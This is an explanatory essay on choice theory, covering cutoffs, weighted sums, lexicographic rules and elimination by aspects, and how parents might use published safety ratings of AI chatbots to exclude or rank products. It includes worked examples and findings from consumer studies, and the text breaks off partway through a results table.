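# Do safety ratings of AI products exclude options or rank them? Non-compensatory choice rules and how users choose

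## The question and the terms it needs

A safety rating is a published grade, score or risk level for the safety of a product or of the company that makes it. Such ratings have long existed for cars and food, and several organisations now issue them for artificial intelligence (AI) products such as chatbots. People can set a minimum rating and reject any product below it, or they can weigh the rating against other features and accept a poor one in return for something else they want. Consumer researchers have studied both ways of choosing for decades, mostly with products such as cameras, phones and cars. There is little direct evidence on how people use AI ratings, so any answer for AI products has to rely on how people choose in other markets.

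A parent choosing a chatbot for a fifteen-year-old might compare the monthly price, how well each chatbot helps with schoolwork, and a safety rating. This situation is common, since 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). In that assessment, the Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on the company to keep teenagers off the product until it is safe for them. One parent who reads this uses the rating to exclude ChatGPT, crossing it off the list without looking at its price. Another uses the rating to rank ChatGPT lower, but remembers that it explains algebra well and may still pick it.

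### The basic terms

An attribute is any quality on which products differ, such as price, speed or safety. A compensatory rule is a way of choosing in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. A parent who follows such a rule might choose a chatbot with a worse safety rating because it is free. Most standard models of consumer choice assume that people follow compensatory rules. As Long and Morrow (2015) explain in *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?*, a study of car design, this means assuming that people weigh every attribute of every product, and that sufficiently attractive attributes can make up for a shortcoming in any other. A non-compensatory rule is a way of choosing in which there is at least one weakness that no strength on other attributes can make up for.

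A cutoff is the worst level of an attribute that a chooser will accept. A parent whose cutoff is "moderate risk" refuses anything riskier at any price. Researchers also speak of a soft cutoff, a limit that a product can violate without being ruled out, though the violation counts heavily against it. A soft cutoff therefore allows compensation, since a large enough advantage on another attribute can outweigh the violation.

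Minimum standards in choice theory go back to the economist Herbert Simon. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he proposed that people who lack the information and computing capacity to find the best option set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that reaches it. A house seller, for example, might take the first offer of $15,000 or more. Economists now call this satisficing. When several things matter at once, as when someone compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige, Simon's chooser sets a minimum for each. Consumer researchers use the term "conjunctive rule" for setting a cutoff on every attribute and accepting only the options that meet them all.

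People often apply cutoffs early, before they compare any options closely. The options that pass this screening and are then seriously compared make up the consideration set. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, give the example of a traveller on a booking site who faces five hundred hotels. The traveller filters for a guest rating of at least 7, a price between $150 and $200 a night, and three stars, which leaves three hotels to consider. Screening like this can be rational. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, point out that American car buyers typically consider five or six of more than 350 models and brands, and that the best of a reasonable half-dozen will be nearly as good as the best of them all and take far less effort to find. This argument is weaker when there are few options to screen.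 A parent who knows of only four chatbots can compare all four, and Hauser and colleagues list small choice sets among the conditions that make such shortcuts less likely.

The outside option is choosing none of the products on offer. For the parent, that means no chatbot, or none for now. This option gives exclusion a precise meaning. In the model that Akchen and Mitrofanov use, a customer prefers every product in the consideration set to buying nothing, and prefers buying nothing to every product outside it. Excluding a chatbot because of its safety rating therefore means that a user would rather go without a chatbot than use that one, which is a much stronger attitude than thinking it worse than its rivals.

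A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, whereas most safety ratings are written by someone other than the developer. Readers can apply a minimum to a rating by picking a level, but to apply one to a system card they must first decide which of its many results should count and what would be a passing result.

### Excluding a product and refusing a trade-off

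Whether people use a safety rating to exclude products or to rank them is a separate question from whether strengths elsewhere can offset a poor rating, but discussions of safety ratings often combine the two. The parent who crosses ChatGPT off the list excludes it and allows no offsetting, while the parent who moves it down the list ranks it and does allow offsetting. Because exclusion and the refusal of trade-offs occur together in this example, they are easy to mistake for the same thing.

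A choice rule can refuse all trade-offs between attributes without excluding any option, as the lexicographic rule does. A person who follows it chooses the best option on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. A parent who puts safety first takes the chatbot with the best safety rating and compares prices only if two chatbots share that rating. No discount would persuade this parent to accept a rating even one level lower. But if all the chatbots have poor ratings, the parent still takes the least bad one.

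A non-compensatory rule can rank products without excluding any. Hauser and colleagues point out that a lexicographic rule puts all the products in order, allowing ties. To use this rule to explain which products people consider, a researcher has to add a cutoff, either on the number of products or on how far down the list of attributes the person goes.

Users can also exclude products while still being willing to trade safety against other qualities. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built a model in which a product that fails the first screening cannot be chosen, and they allowed the screening itself to be compensatory. A parent who screens this way judges each chatbot on its price, ability and safety together, and drops those whose total is too low. A poor safety rating hurts a chatbot's chances of staying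 on the list, but outstanding ability can keep it there.

| Way of choosing | Does the parent rule out any product? | Can price or ability offset a poor safety rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing all attributes of all products | No | Yes |
| Lexicographic rule with safety first | No | No |
| Cutoff on the safety rating | Yes | No |
| Cutoff on an overall impression | Yes | Yes |

The rules in these rows are easier to tell apart in practice than in mathematics. As Hauser and colleagues note, a weighted sum can imitate a lexicographic rule if the weight on safety is large enough to outweigh all the other attributes combined. A rule is compensatory in practice only if some realistic advantage would make the person accept the worse safety rating.

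The difference between ranking and excluding is clearest when every available product has a bad rating. Suppose a school permits only two chatbots, both with the worst safety rating. A parent who weighs safety against other attributes picks the one with the better overall balance. A lexicographic parent finds them tied on safety and chooses by the next attribute. A parent with a firm cutoff on safety takes neither, but may not keep to that cutoff. Simon thought that aspiration levels fall when people have trouble finding anything satisfactory, and that people may also widen their search. He called this a "vague principle" and did not measure it. If it holds for safety ratings, a parent's refusal of one chatbot when better ones are available is weak evidence that the parent would go without a chatbot if no better one were available.

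### How a rating is built and how a user applies it

An organisation that rates products must also decide whether strengths in one area can offset failures in another, because it usually measures many things and combines them into one grade. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a five-level scale and an overall rating that is deliberately not an average, because averaging would let strengths in some areas offset failures in "life-or-death ones". If testers find a severe harm often enough, it determines the overall rating however well the product does elsewhere.

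This makes the rating itself non-compensatory, but parents can still weigh it against other considerations. A parent can read "Unacceptable Risk" and choose the product anyway because the teenager already uses it every day. The reverse is just as possible. A rater might average a dozen test results into a mark out of ten, and a school might then refuse every chatbot with a mark below seven. The school's cutoff would be strict, but the average would let strengths offset weaknesses, so a chatbot that responded badly to talk of self-harm could pass because of its good marks for privacy and accuracy.

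The wording of a grade also matters, because "unacceptable" suggests where the cutoff should lie and a score of 62 does not. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the Institute, writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that families and schools cannot learn from a leaderboard score alone whether a product is "safe enough to use". But readers do not necessarily adopt the cutoff that a label suggests. A news story on the website of the television station KVIA described Common Sense Media's earlier AI assessments as reports that "rank the tools" from minimal risk to unacceptable. This describes the scale fairly but omits the idea that the bottom level is a reason to stop using the product. Only evidence on what people choose can establish whether they use such a label as a cutoff.

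### What a developer gains from a better rating

The answer matters most for the incentives of companies that make AI products. Suppose that nearly all parents refuse any chatbot rated worse than "moderate risk" and otherwise choose by price and ability. A developer whose product is rated "high risk" could then compete for all of these customers by reaching "moderate risk". Improvements that fall short of that level would earn nothing, and neither would improvements beyond it, because these parents consider only price and ability once a chatbot is safe enough to accept. A developer who cares only about sales would therefore meet the minimum as cheaply as possible.

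If parents weigh safety against everything else, every improvement that shows up in the rating wins over some of those who were already close to choosing the product. But the developer can also make up for a bad rating by cutting the price or adding features, and will do so whenever that costs less than making the product safer.

Lexicographic parents would create a third kind of market, in which a safety improvement attracts customers only if it moves a product into first place, alone or tied. A developer would win all of these parents by overtaking the safest rival by the smallest visible margin, but would gain none by rising from fifth place to second. Where several products share the top grade, their developers would compete on the next attribute.

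The argument about clearing the minimum assumes that buyers share a common one. Parents may well have different cutoffs. One might refuse "high risk" products, while another refuses anything above "low". Each improvement in a product's rating would then meet some parents' minimum, and sales would rise gradually, much as they would if every parent weighed safety against other features. Hauser and colleagues accept that a weighing model may approximate such a varied population quite well. The incentive to stop at a minimum should therefore be strongest where many buyers share one, for instance because a large school system has written it into its purchasing rules.

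Buyers may also screen out products for reasons other than safety, so a good safety record may not help. Hauser and colleagues give the example of Buick, a brand of the carmaker General Motors (GM). In 2008 Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a well-known dependability study. Yet about half of American consumers, and almost two-thirds of those in California, rejected GM cars without evaluating them. Spending on safety or reliability could not win over these consumers, because they never compared the cars on either. Similarly, a good safety record would not help a chatbot developer if parents dismissed its product because of its price or the developer's reputation.

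Adding a feature may win few buyers if the people who insist on it also refuse to pay more for it. Hauser and colleagues report a study of handheld satellite navigation devices that estimated the effect of adding an extra-bright display and charging $50 more. A model that assumed respondents weighed features against price implied a gain of 11% in market share, while a model that allowed for screening implied only 2%, because the respondents who screened for a bright display tended to screen out higher prices as well. These figures should not be applied to AI products, but if the parents who are strictest about safety are also strict about price, a safer chatbot with a higher subscription fee may sell far worse than a survey of average preferences would suggest.

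This kind of mistake can be hard to notice from sales figures. Long and Morrow simulated a car market in which every buyer first screened by body style, considering only saloons or only pickup trucks, for example. They fitted several models to the simulated sales and used each one to choose new designs. Models in which buyers weighed features instead of screening could predict sales fairly well and still lead the manufacturer to less profitable designs. A company relying on such a model might therefore misjudge which improvements its customers would reward. The simulation cannot show how often real people screen, because the researchers built the screening into it.

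## How elimination and weighted ranking lead to different choices

People who follow different rules can choose different products from the same list, and can react differently when a developer improves one of the products. Suppose a parent is comparing four chatbots, each scored out of 100 for safety and for ability.

| Chatbot | Safety | Ability | 0.3 × safety + 0.7 × ability |
|---|---|---|---|
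| A | 80 | 70 | 73.0 |
| B | 62 | 95 | 85.1 |
| C | 55 | 99 | 85.8 |
| D | 90 | 50 | 62.0 |

No chatbot beats another on both marks, so the choice depends on how the parent handles the conflict between them.

### Weighing the marks

The standard compensatory rule is a weighted sum. The parent gives each attribute a weight, multiplies each mark by its weight, and adds up the results:

Uᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₖxᵢₖ

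Here xᵢ₁ is the mark of option i on attribute 1, w₁ is the weight of that attribute, and k is the number of attributes. With weights of 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for ability, the parent chooses C, narrowly ahead of B. C's safety mark is seven points lower than B's, which lowers its weighted score by 2.1 points, but its ability mark is four points higher, which raises the score by 2.8. One point of ability makes up for about 2.3 points of safety, however low the safety mark already is.

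Real people are less consistent than this. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review experiments in which people faced the same pairs of similarly valuable gambles twice, and typically changed their minds on about a quarter of them. Researchers therefore usually convert the weighted sum into a probability. The most common way to do so is the multinomial logit model, which gives each of n options the probability

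P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)]

The larger the weights, the more closely choices follow the scores. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the parent chooses C about two-thirds of the time and B almost all of the rest. Weights of 0.03 and 0.07 have the same ratio but make the choice more random. The parent then chooses C 43% of the time, B 40%, A 12% and D 4%.

### Setting minimums

With cutoffs c₁ to cₖ, a parent who follows the conjunctive rule accepts option i only if

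xᵢ₁ ≥ c₁ and xᵢ₂ ≥ c₂ and … and xᵢₖ ≥ cₖ

If the parent does not care about an attribute, its cutoff is so low that every option passes. A parent with a safety cutoff of 60 and no real cutoff on ability rejects C and keeps A, B and D. The rule only removes options, so the parent needs another rule to choose among the three that remain. If the parent then picks the most able one, they choose B.

Under the disjunctive rule, the parent accepts an option that reaches the cutoff on at least one attribute, rather than on all of them. With cutoffs of 85 for safety and 97 for ability, the parent accepts D for its safety and C for its ability. Researchers usually group this rule with the non-compensatory ones, but it does not enforce a safety minimum, because a chatbot with an ability mark of 97 is accepted however unsafe it is.

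People can also combine the two, allowing some trade-offs while keeping a firm minimum. Under a rule called disjunctions of conjunctions, they have several lists of minimums and accept any option that meets every minimum on at least one list. A parent might accept any chatbot that scores at least 85 for safety, or at least 60 for safety and 90 for ability. The parent would then accept D and B but reject A, even though A is safer than B and more able than D. High ability lowers the safety requirement from 85 to 60, but no amount of ability lowers it further.

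Under the lexicographic rule, one option beats another if it is better on the most important attribute on which they differ. A parent who puts safety first chooses D, even though it is the least capable of the four.

### What changes when a rating improves

Suppose C's developer raises its safety mark from 55 to 61 and the other marks stay the same. Alternatively, suppose only A improves, from 80 to 90.

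| Rule | Original choice | C's safety rises to 61 | A's safety rises to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.3 and 0.7) | C | C | C |
| Safety cutoff of 60, then ability | B | C | B |
| Lexicographic, safety first | D | D | A |

The parent with a cutoff switches to C because C now passes and is more capable than B. The lexicographic parent does not react to C but chooses A, because A's improvement ties it with D and A is more capable. The parent using a weighted sum chooses C throughout.

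The improvements still have some effect on people who weigh the marks. In the logit model with the smaller weights, C's probability rises from 43% to 48% when its safety mark reaches 61, and A's rises from 12% to 16% when its mark reaches 90. These probabilities rise gradually with each point, whereas parents with a cutoff of 60 all switch to C at once.

It is hard to tell from a single choice which rule someone follows, because different rules can lead to the same choice. A parent who weighs safety and ability equally also chooses B, which averages 78.5 against 77 for C. If C's safety mark rises to 59, its average becomes 79 and this parent switches to it. The parent with the cutoff stays with B, because 59 is still below the cutoff.

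### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. It combines elimination with chance. The chooser considers the aspects that some of the options have and others lack, and picks one at random, with heavier aspects more likely to come up. The chooser then drops every option without that aspect and repeats the process with the options that remain. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, give Tversky's formula for the probability of choosing option i from a set S. In slightly simplified notation, it is

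P(i, S) = Σ (wₐ / W) × P(i, Sₐ)

The sum covers every aspect a that option i has and at least one other option in S lacks. Here wₐ is the weight of aspect a, W is the total weight of all aspects that some but not all options in S have, and Sₐ is the set of options left after the chooser picks a. The formula is recursive because it calculates the probability of choosing i from S using the probabilities of choosing i from the smaller sets Sₐ. When only one option is left, its probability is 1.

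A user is choosing among three chatbots, X, Y and Z. X and Y share the aspect "rated safe", which has a weight of 2, and each also has one private aspect, a feature no other option has, with a weight of 1. Z is not rated safe but has a private aspect with a weight of 3. The four weights add up to 7.

The parent can end up choosing X in two ways. With probability 1/7, the parent picks X's private aspect first, which eliminates Y and Z. With probability 2/7, the parent picks "rated safe" first, which eliminates only Z. The choice between X and Y then depends on their private aspects, which give each an even chance. X's total probability is therefore 1/7 + (2/7 × 1/2) = 2/7. Y's is also 2/7, and Z's is 3/7.

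The logit model gives a different answer. It is a version of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, in which each option has a fixed value v and

P(i) = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

In the logit model, vᵢ equals exp(Uᵢ). If the parent compares the chatbots two at a time, elimination by aspects predicts an even choice in every pair. X has aspects with a total weight of 3 that Z lacks, and Z has one aspect of weight 3 that X lacks. X and Y differ only in their private aspects, which each have a weight of 1. To match these even odds, Luce's rule has to give all three chatbots the same value, so it predicts that the parent chooses each a third of the time.

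The two predictions differ because Luce's rule assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. Suppose X and Z each have half the market before Y enters. Under Luce's rule, Y takes 1/6 of the market from each of them. Under elimination by aspects, Y takes 3/14 from X and only 1/14 from Z, so a new chatbot with a safe rating would win three times as many customers from the rival that shares the rating as from the one that lacks it.

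Adding an option can change which product leads. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give an example with two luxury cars, a Lexus and an Infiniti, and a cheaper Ford Focus. When buyers compare only two cars, they choose the Lexus over the Focus 54% of the time and the Infiniti over the Focus 56% of the time. When all three are available, the Focus leads with 43%, followed by the Infiniti with 38% and the Lexus with 19%, because the luxury cars split the buyers who want the qualities those cars share.

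Real choices often violate the independence assumption. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that this assumption is logically equivalent to a condition on pairs of options. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In one experiment, a quarter of all possible sets of three gambles violated this condition. In another, where people chose which celebrity they would like to talk to for an hour, 46% of the sets did.

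These violations count against the simple logit model, but they do not show that people eliminate options. The nested logit model groups similar products, so it also allows them to take customers mainly from one another, but people in that model still weigh every attribute. *EBA Nested Logit Models* shows that nested logit is equivalent to a special case of elimination by aspects. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, places logit, nested logit and elimination by aspects in one larger family, in which a choice between two options depends on the difference in their value divided by a measure of how dissimilar they are. Evidence that safe-rated chatbots compete mostly with one another would therefore fit both elimination and weighing.

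Kohli and Jedidi also prove that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a lexicographic rule with a random order of aspects. Each time a person chooses, they order the aspects, with those that have more weight tending to come earlier, and then follow that order strictly. A parent who puts "rated safe" first will not choose Z, whatever else it offers, while one who starts with an aspect that only Z has will drop X and Y despite their ratings.

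Neither choice involves a trade-off, but Z's developer can still make up for the missing safety rating in the market as a whole. If the weight of Z's private aspect doubles from 3 to 6, Z's probability of being chosen rises from 3/7 (43%) to 6/10 (60%). Sales figures could therefore look as if strengths offset a poor safety rating, even if no individual makes that trade-off.

### When every option passes or every option fails

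In Tversky's model, an aspect can eliminate options only if some of the remaining ones have it and others do not. Suppose that Z also earns a safe rating, so that all three chatbots have one. The rating can no longer eliminate any of them, so the choice depends only on the private aspects, with their weights of 1, 1 and 3. The probabilities become 1/5 for X, 1/5 for Y and 3/5 for Z. The model predicts the same probabilities if X and Y instead lose their ratings, so that none of the three is rated safe.

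Researchers also use a deterministic version of the model, in which the person goes through the aspects in a fixed order of importance. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) defines the rule for each attribute. The person drops the options with the lower value, but if all the options have the same value, even if they all fail, the person keeps them and moves on to the next attribute.

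A strict conjunctive chooser compares each chatbot with a fixed standard. If every chatbot passes, the chooser picks one on other grounds, and if every chatbot fails, the chooser takes the outside option. Elimination by aspects instead compares the products with one another.

Under elimination by aspects, a parent can choose to go without a chatbot only if "no chatbot" is itself one of the options and has a relevant aspect. Suppose that X, Y and Z are all unsafe, and that "no chatbot" has the aspect "avoids an unsafe chatbot", with a weight of 2. The weights again add up to 7, so the parent goes without a chatbot with probability 2/7, while the strict conjunctive chooser would always go without one.

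A logit model that includes the outside option also predicts a partial response. If three chatbots and "no chatbot" all have a score of 0, each has a 25% probability of being chosen. If a loss of safety lowers every chatbot's score by 1, the probability of choosing no chatbot rises to about 48%. The three chatbots still divide the remaining users equally because their scores are still equal.

If a rating organisation gives every product on the market the same poor grade, the grade doesn't help users choose between them, whether they use elimination or weighted ranking. It can influence only people who are willing to go without a product or wait for a better one.

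### When weights imitate elimination

When products either have or lack each feature, a weighted sum imitates a lexicographic rule only if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Suppose four features have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A product with only the most important feature scores 8 and beats a product with the other three, which scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The same holds further down the list, since 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, follow earlier researchers in calling such weights non-compensatory.

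When scales have many levels, weighted ranking needs much more extreme weights to match lexicographic choices. A parent who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and ability a weight of 0.3 chooses D among the four original chatbots, as the lexicographic parent does. But if a fifth chatbot appears with 89 for safety and 60 for ability, it scores 80.3 against 78 for D, and this parent switches to it. The lexicographic parent stays with D because its safety score is 90.

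If safety and ability are both marked in whole numbers out of 100, a weighted sum will always give the same choices as the lexicographic rule only if one point of safety outweighs 100 points of ability. If the rater instead uses five evenly spaced safety grades, each step is worth 25 points, so a safety weight just over four times the ability weight is enough. Coarse grades therefore make it harder to tell someone who cares a great deal about safety from someone who refuses to trade any of it for ability.

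A weighted sum can produce the same choices as an elimination rule, so researchers who want to compare the two need to restrict the weights. One solution is a q-compensatory rule, a weighted sum in which no attribute is more than q times as important as any other. An attribute's importance is the difference between what its best and worst levels contribute to the score. Hauser and colleagues give 4 as the typical value of q. When q is 4, the parent's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 meet the restriction, since 0.7 is about 2.3 times 0.3. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do not, because the largest is eight times the smallest.

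Hauser and colleagues state that such a limit leaves no overlap between the two families, but this depends on the number of features. With three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy the limit and still produce a lexicographic rule, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. With four such features, a rule is fully lexicographic only if the top weight is more than four times the smallest, so a limit of 4 does separate the families.

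The restriction also excludes some people who are willing to make trade-offs. A parent who considers safety six times as important as ability does not follow a q-compensatory rule with a limit of 4, but would still give up one point of safety for seven points of ability on a scale of 0 to 100. If a q-compensatory rule predicts choices poorly in an experiment, the participants may refuse to trade safety, or they may trade it only for large gains in ability.

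### When simple elimination works well

Elimination can lead people to choose a product they would have rejected if they had weighed all the attributes. Hogarth and Karelaia studied how often this happens when the best option is defined as the one with the highest weighted sum. They applied a rule called take-the-best to pairs of options described by three yes-or-no attributes. The rule chooses the option that is better on the most important attribute where the two differ.

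Three such attributes allow eight different profiles and therefore 28 pairs. Take-the-best is right in every pair when the weights are non-compensatory, and in 27 pairs (96%) when they are compensatory, meaning that the two smaller weights together exceed the largest. With compensatory weights, counting strengths without weighting them is right in 89% of pairs on average, because six pairs tie and the chooser has to settle them by chance. Using take-the-best to break those ties makes counting right in every pair.

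The 96% figure makes elimination look more reliable than it is for decisions about safety. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, so any reasonable rule picks the right one. Someone who recognised those pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would be right about 84% of the time. Take-the-best gets one pair wrong, in which one option has only the most important attribute and the other has only the remaining two. If safety is the most important attribute, this is a choice between a safe chatbot that is expensive and less capable and an unsafe one that is cheap and capable. A parent who uses take-the-best and faces this choice more than once in 28 decisions would make more mistakes than the 96% figure suggests.

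*Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives*, a later paper by the same two researchers, extends the comparison to larger sets of options. Deterministic elimination by aspects performed very well under a range of conditions. When preferences were strongly compensatory, counting each option's strengths and using elimination only to break ties worked better. The paper stresses that these results depend on the attributes having only two levels.

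Baucells Alibés and colleagues explain why elimination does so well in these settings using cumulative dominance, which compares running totals. If one product has the profile (1, 0, 1) and another has (0, 1, 1), with the most important attribute first, their running totals are 1, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2. The first product's running total is never lower, so its weighted sum is at least as high under any weights that follow the order of importance. Whenever one option's running totals are at least as high as all the others' at every step, deterministic elimination by aspects chooses a best option, so people need to know only which attributes matter more, not by how much.

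When no option leads all the way through, the possible loss is still limited. Let r\* be the number of attributes, counting from the most important, over which at least one option keeps up with or leads every other. On a scale where the best possible option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the loss from elimination is at most

(k − r\*) / k

The pair that take-the-best gets wrong has profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first product's running total leads or ties through the first two attributes and then falls behind, so k is 3, r\* is 2, and the loss is at most one-third, which occurs when all three weights are equal. Someone who counts strengths would choose the second product, and would lose almost the whole scale if nearly all the weight is on the first attribute. This is an argument for screening on safety first when people are sure that it matters most but unsure by how much.

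A lexicographic rule, which compares safety first and uses ability only to break ties, can lead to worse choices when marks are more detailed. If safety and ability are each scored from 0 to 100 and matter equally to a parent, the loss can be almost half the scale. For example, the rule would select a chatbot with 51 for safety and 0 for ability over one with 50 for safety and 100 for ability, although their average scores are 25.5 and 75. A safety cutoff of 50 would have kept both chatbots and let the parent choose the more able one.

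These calculations also depend on which products are available. Baucells Alibés and colleagues found that elimination was almost certain to find a best option when most options had most of the desirable attributes, or when an option that was good in one respect tended to be good in others. They did not analyse markets where options that are strong on one attribute tend to be weak on another. The four chatbots at the start of this section form such a market, because the safer a chatbot is, the less able it is. If real chatbots follow the same pattern, the good average results for elimination may not apply to them.

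## How researchers detect elimination and what they have found

Researchers cannot observe a choice rule directly, so they infer it from the products people choose, the products people say they would consider, or what people say and do while deciding. With each method, one rule can look like another, so any estimate of how many people screen depends partly on the method. The studies in this section cover cameras, phones, cars and other consumer products, but none covers AI products.

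### Inferring a hidden screening stage from choices

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described products whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Gilbride and Allenby analysed one in which 302 people were offered six cameras per question and could choose one or none. The data included only the final choices, so the researchers assumed a hidden first stage in which participants dropped every camera that failed a personal cutoff before weighing the attributes of the rest. They then estimated the cutoffs and weights that best explained each person's choices, using patterns in the whole sample where one person's choices weren't enough to determine them.

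If a participant never picks a camera costing more than $400, even when it is clearly the best one on offer, the model will give a high probability to a price cutoff near $400. Picking such a camera even once rules that cutoff out. An inferred cutoff means only that no advantage in the experiment was large enough to overcome it, and a still better camera might have changed the participant's mind.

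The camera study estimated that 92% of participants were likely to have screened. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) reports that 58% of them screened on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three, while 8% of participants weighed all the features.

A later analysis of the same data produced a lower figure. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, fitted a similar model to the camera choices and to two experiments with German students. They held back two of each person's choices and tested how often each model predicted them.

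| Product | Participants | Products per question | Estimated share who screened | Correct predictions, screening model | Correct predictions, weighing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 302 | 6 | 72% | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| Printers | 121 | 4 | 68% | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Smartphones | 148 | 3 | 82% | 62.0% | 58.2% |

Screening improved the predictions for all three products, but by less than four percentage points. The researchers also tried a model in which people could reject a product for having too much of something or for being too cheap. Under this model, 67% of the camera participants refused low-priced cameras, perhaps because they took a low price as a sign of poor quality. The model predicted 45.2% of the held-back choices, almost the same as the model without such refusals, so two models can predict choices about equally well even when they differ on what two-thirds of the participants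 refuse.

Even if most people screen, few may screen on any particular attribute. In the 2021 analysis, 42% of the camera participants had a cutoff on price, 25% on body style, and about 13% each on the zoom lens and the display of settings. For each of the other seven features, fewer than 2% had a cutoff. So a finding that 72% of people screen on something does not imply that many would screen on a safety rating.

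Choice experiments may also miss some screening. Researchers usually select the product descriptions on the assumption that people consider every option, according to *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model*, which offers a design method that allows for screening. Wamhoff and Baumgartner note that researchers also tend to leave out attribute levels that many people would refuse outright. An "unacceptable" safety grade could easily be such a level, so an experiment on chatbots would have to include it deliberately.

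### Asking which products people would consider

Researchers can ask about the first stage instead of inferring it. Yee and colleagues showed 339 students descriptions of 32 smartphones. About half the students marked the phones they would seriously consider and then ranked those, while the others ranked all 32. After an unrelated puzzle, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones, and the researchers tested their predictions against these rankings.

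The researchers then looked for the lexicographic rule that best matched each student's answers. The phones differed on 16 aspects, such as having a flip design or costing $499, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Each order produces a ranking of the phones, and the best order is the one whose ranking conflicts with the student's answers on the fewest pairs of phones. The researchers proved that the number of new conflicts an aspect adds depends on which aspects come before it, but not on their order. A computer therefore had to check only 65,536 combinations of aspects per student, which took about two seconds.

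Researchers cannot tell from a consideration set alone which rule produced it. Suppose a parent would consider only chatbots that are free and rated safe. The parent may have set two cutoffs, as in the conjunctive rule. They may have ranked the chatbots by safety and then by price, as in a lexicographic rule, and kept only the top group. Or they may have eliminated the chatbots not rated safe and the paid ones, in either order. Even a weighted sum could produce this set, if the parent gives a chatbot one point for being free and one for being rated safe, and considers only those with two points.

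A ranking of the rejected products gives more information. If the parent consistently ranks safe paid chatbots above unsafe free ones, safety matters more to them than price. A purely conjunctive rule does not rank the products it rejects. But asking for a full ranking may change how people decide. In the smartphone study, the lexicographic model predicted better than a restricted weighted model when students ranked every phone. When students marked the phones they would consider and ranked only those, the two models predicted about equally well. Ranking all 32 phones took more effort, which may have encouraged simpler rules, but it also gave the researchers more data for estimating them.

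The wording of the question also affects the results. In the study of satellite navigation (GPS) devices that Hauser and colleagues describe, people formed smaller consideration sets when they marked the devices they would consider than when they marked those they would reject, though the rules they used changed much less.

High accuracy in predicting which products people consider can also be misleading. If people consider 20% of the products, a model that predicts they will consider none is right 80% of the time. Randomly marking 20% of the products as considered is right 68% of the time.

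### Asking about the rule or watching people use it

Researchers can also ask people to explain how they decide. In a study of car buyers that Hauser and colleagues report, participants sorted descriptions of 100 vehicles into three piles: would consider, would not consider, and unsure. They sorted the first 50 in silence and commented aloud on the rest, then looked through their piles and described their rules. The researchers filmed the sessions, and independent judges classified the rules.

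Most participants (87%) took less than eight seconds per vehicle, and 76% used a rule that the judges considered simple. Simple rules are often relevant to elimination because they tend to ignore most attributes, but they don't necessarily rule out trade-offs. Someone who looks only at price and fuel economy may still accept worse fuel economy for a lower price.

In another study, researchers asked people to write an email to a friend who would buy a mobile phone for them. One participant in Hong Kong set a maximum price, refused any pink phone and listed some preferred brands. They called camera resolution unimportant but still wanted at least one megapixel. An attribute can therefore have a cutoff even if it matters little once a product meets it. The researchers classed 78% of participants as both applying cutoffs and weighing attributes. Three weeks later, participants judged 32 phones,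 and the rules from the emails predicted their judgments about as well as rules inferred from earlier judgments.

Some researchers instead record how people gather information. They may hide product attributes behind cards or buttons and note the order in which people uncover them. Someone who looks at every attribute of every product could be weighing them all, while someone who checks one attribute across all the products and then ignores several of the products is probably eliminating. But this method shows only what people looked at, not how they combined the information. Asking people to explain their choices can fill some of the gaps, although they may forget their reasons or make them up.

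### How well weighted models predict

The strongest evidence against treating people as strict eliminators is that ordinary weighted models are hard to outperform. Yee and colleagues tested three models on their smartphone data and on an older study in which 201 people rated 16 computers. One model was lexicographic, one was a weighted sum with no limit on the weights, and one was a weighted sum in which no aspect could count more than four times as much as any other. They measured how often each model ranked two new products correctly and how often it identified the person's favourite.

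| Model | Phones: pairs in the right order | Phones: favourite identified | Computers: pairs in the right order | Computers: favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 74.5% | 59.7% | 79.0% | 68.6% |
| Weighted, no limit | 74.3% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 69.2% |
| Weighted, limit of 4 | about 70% | about 49% | 66.4% | 55.2% |

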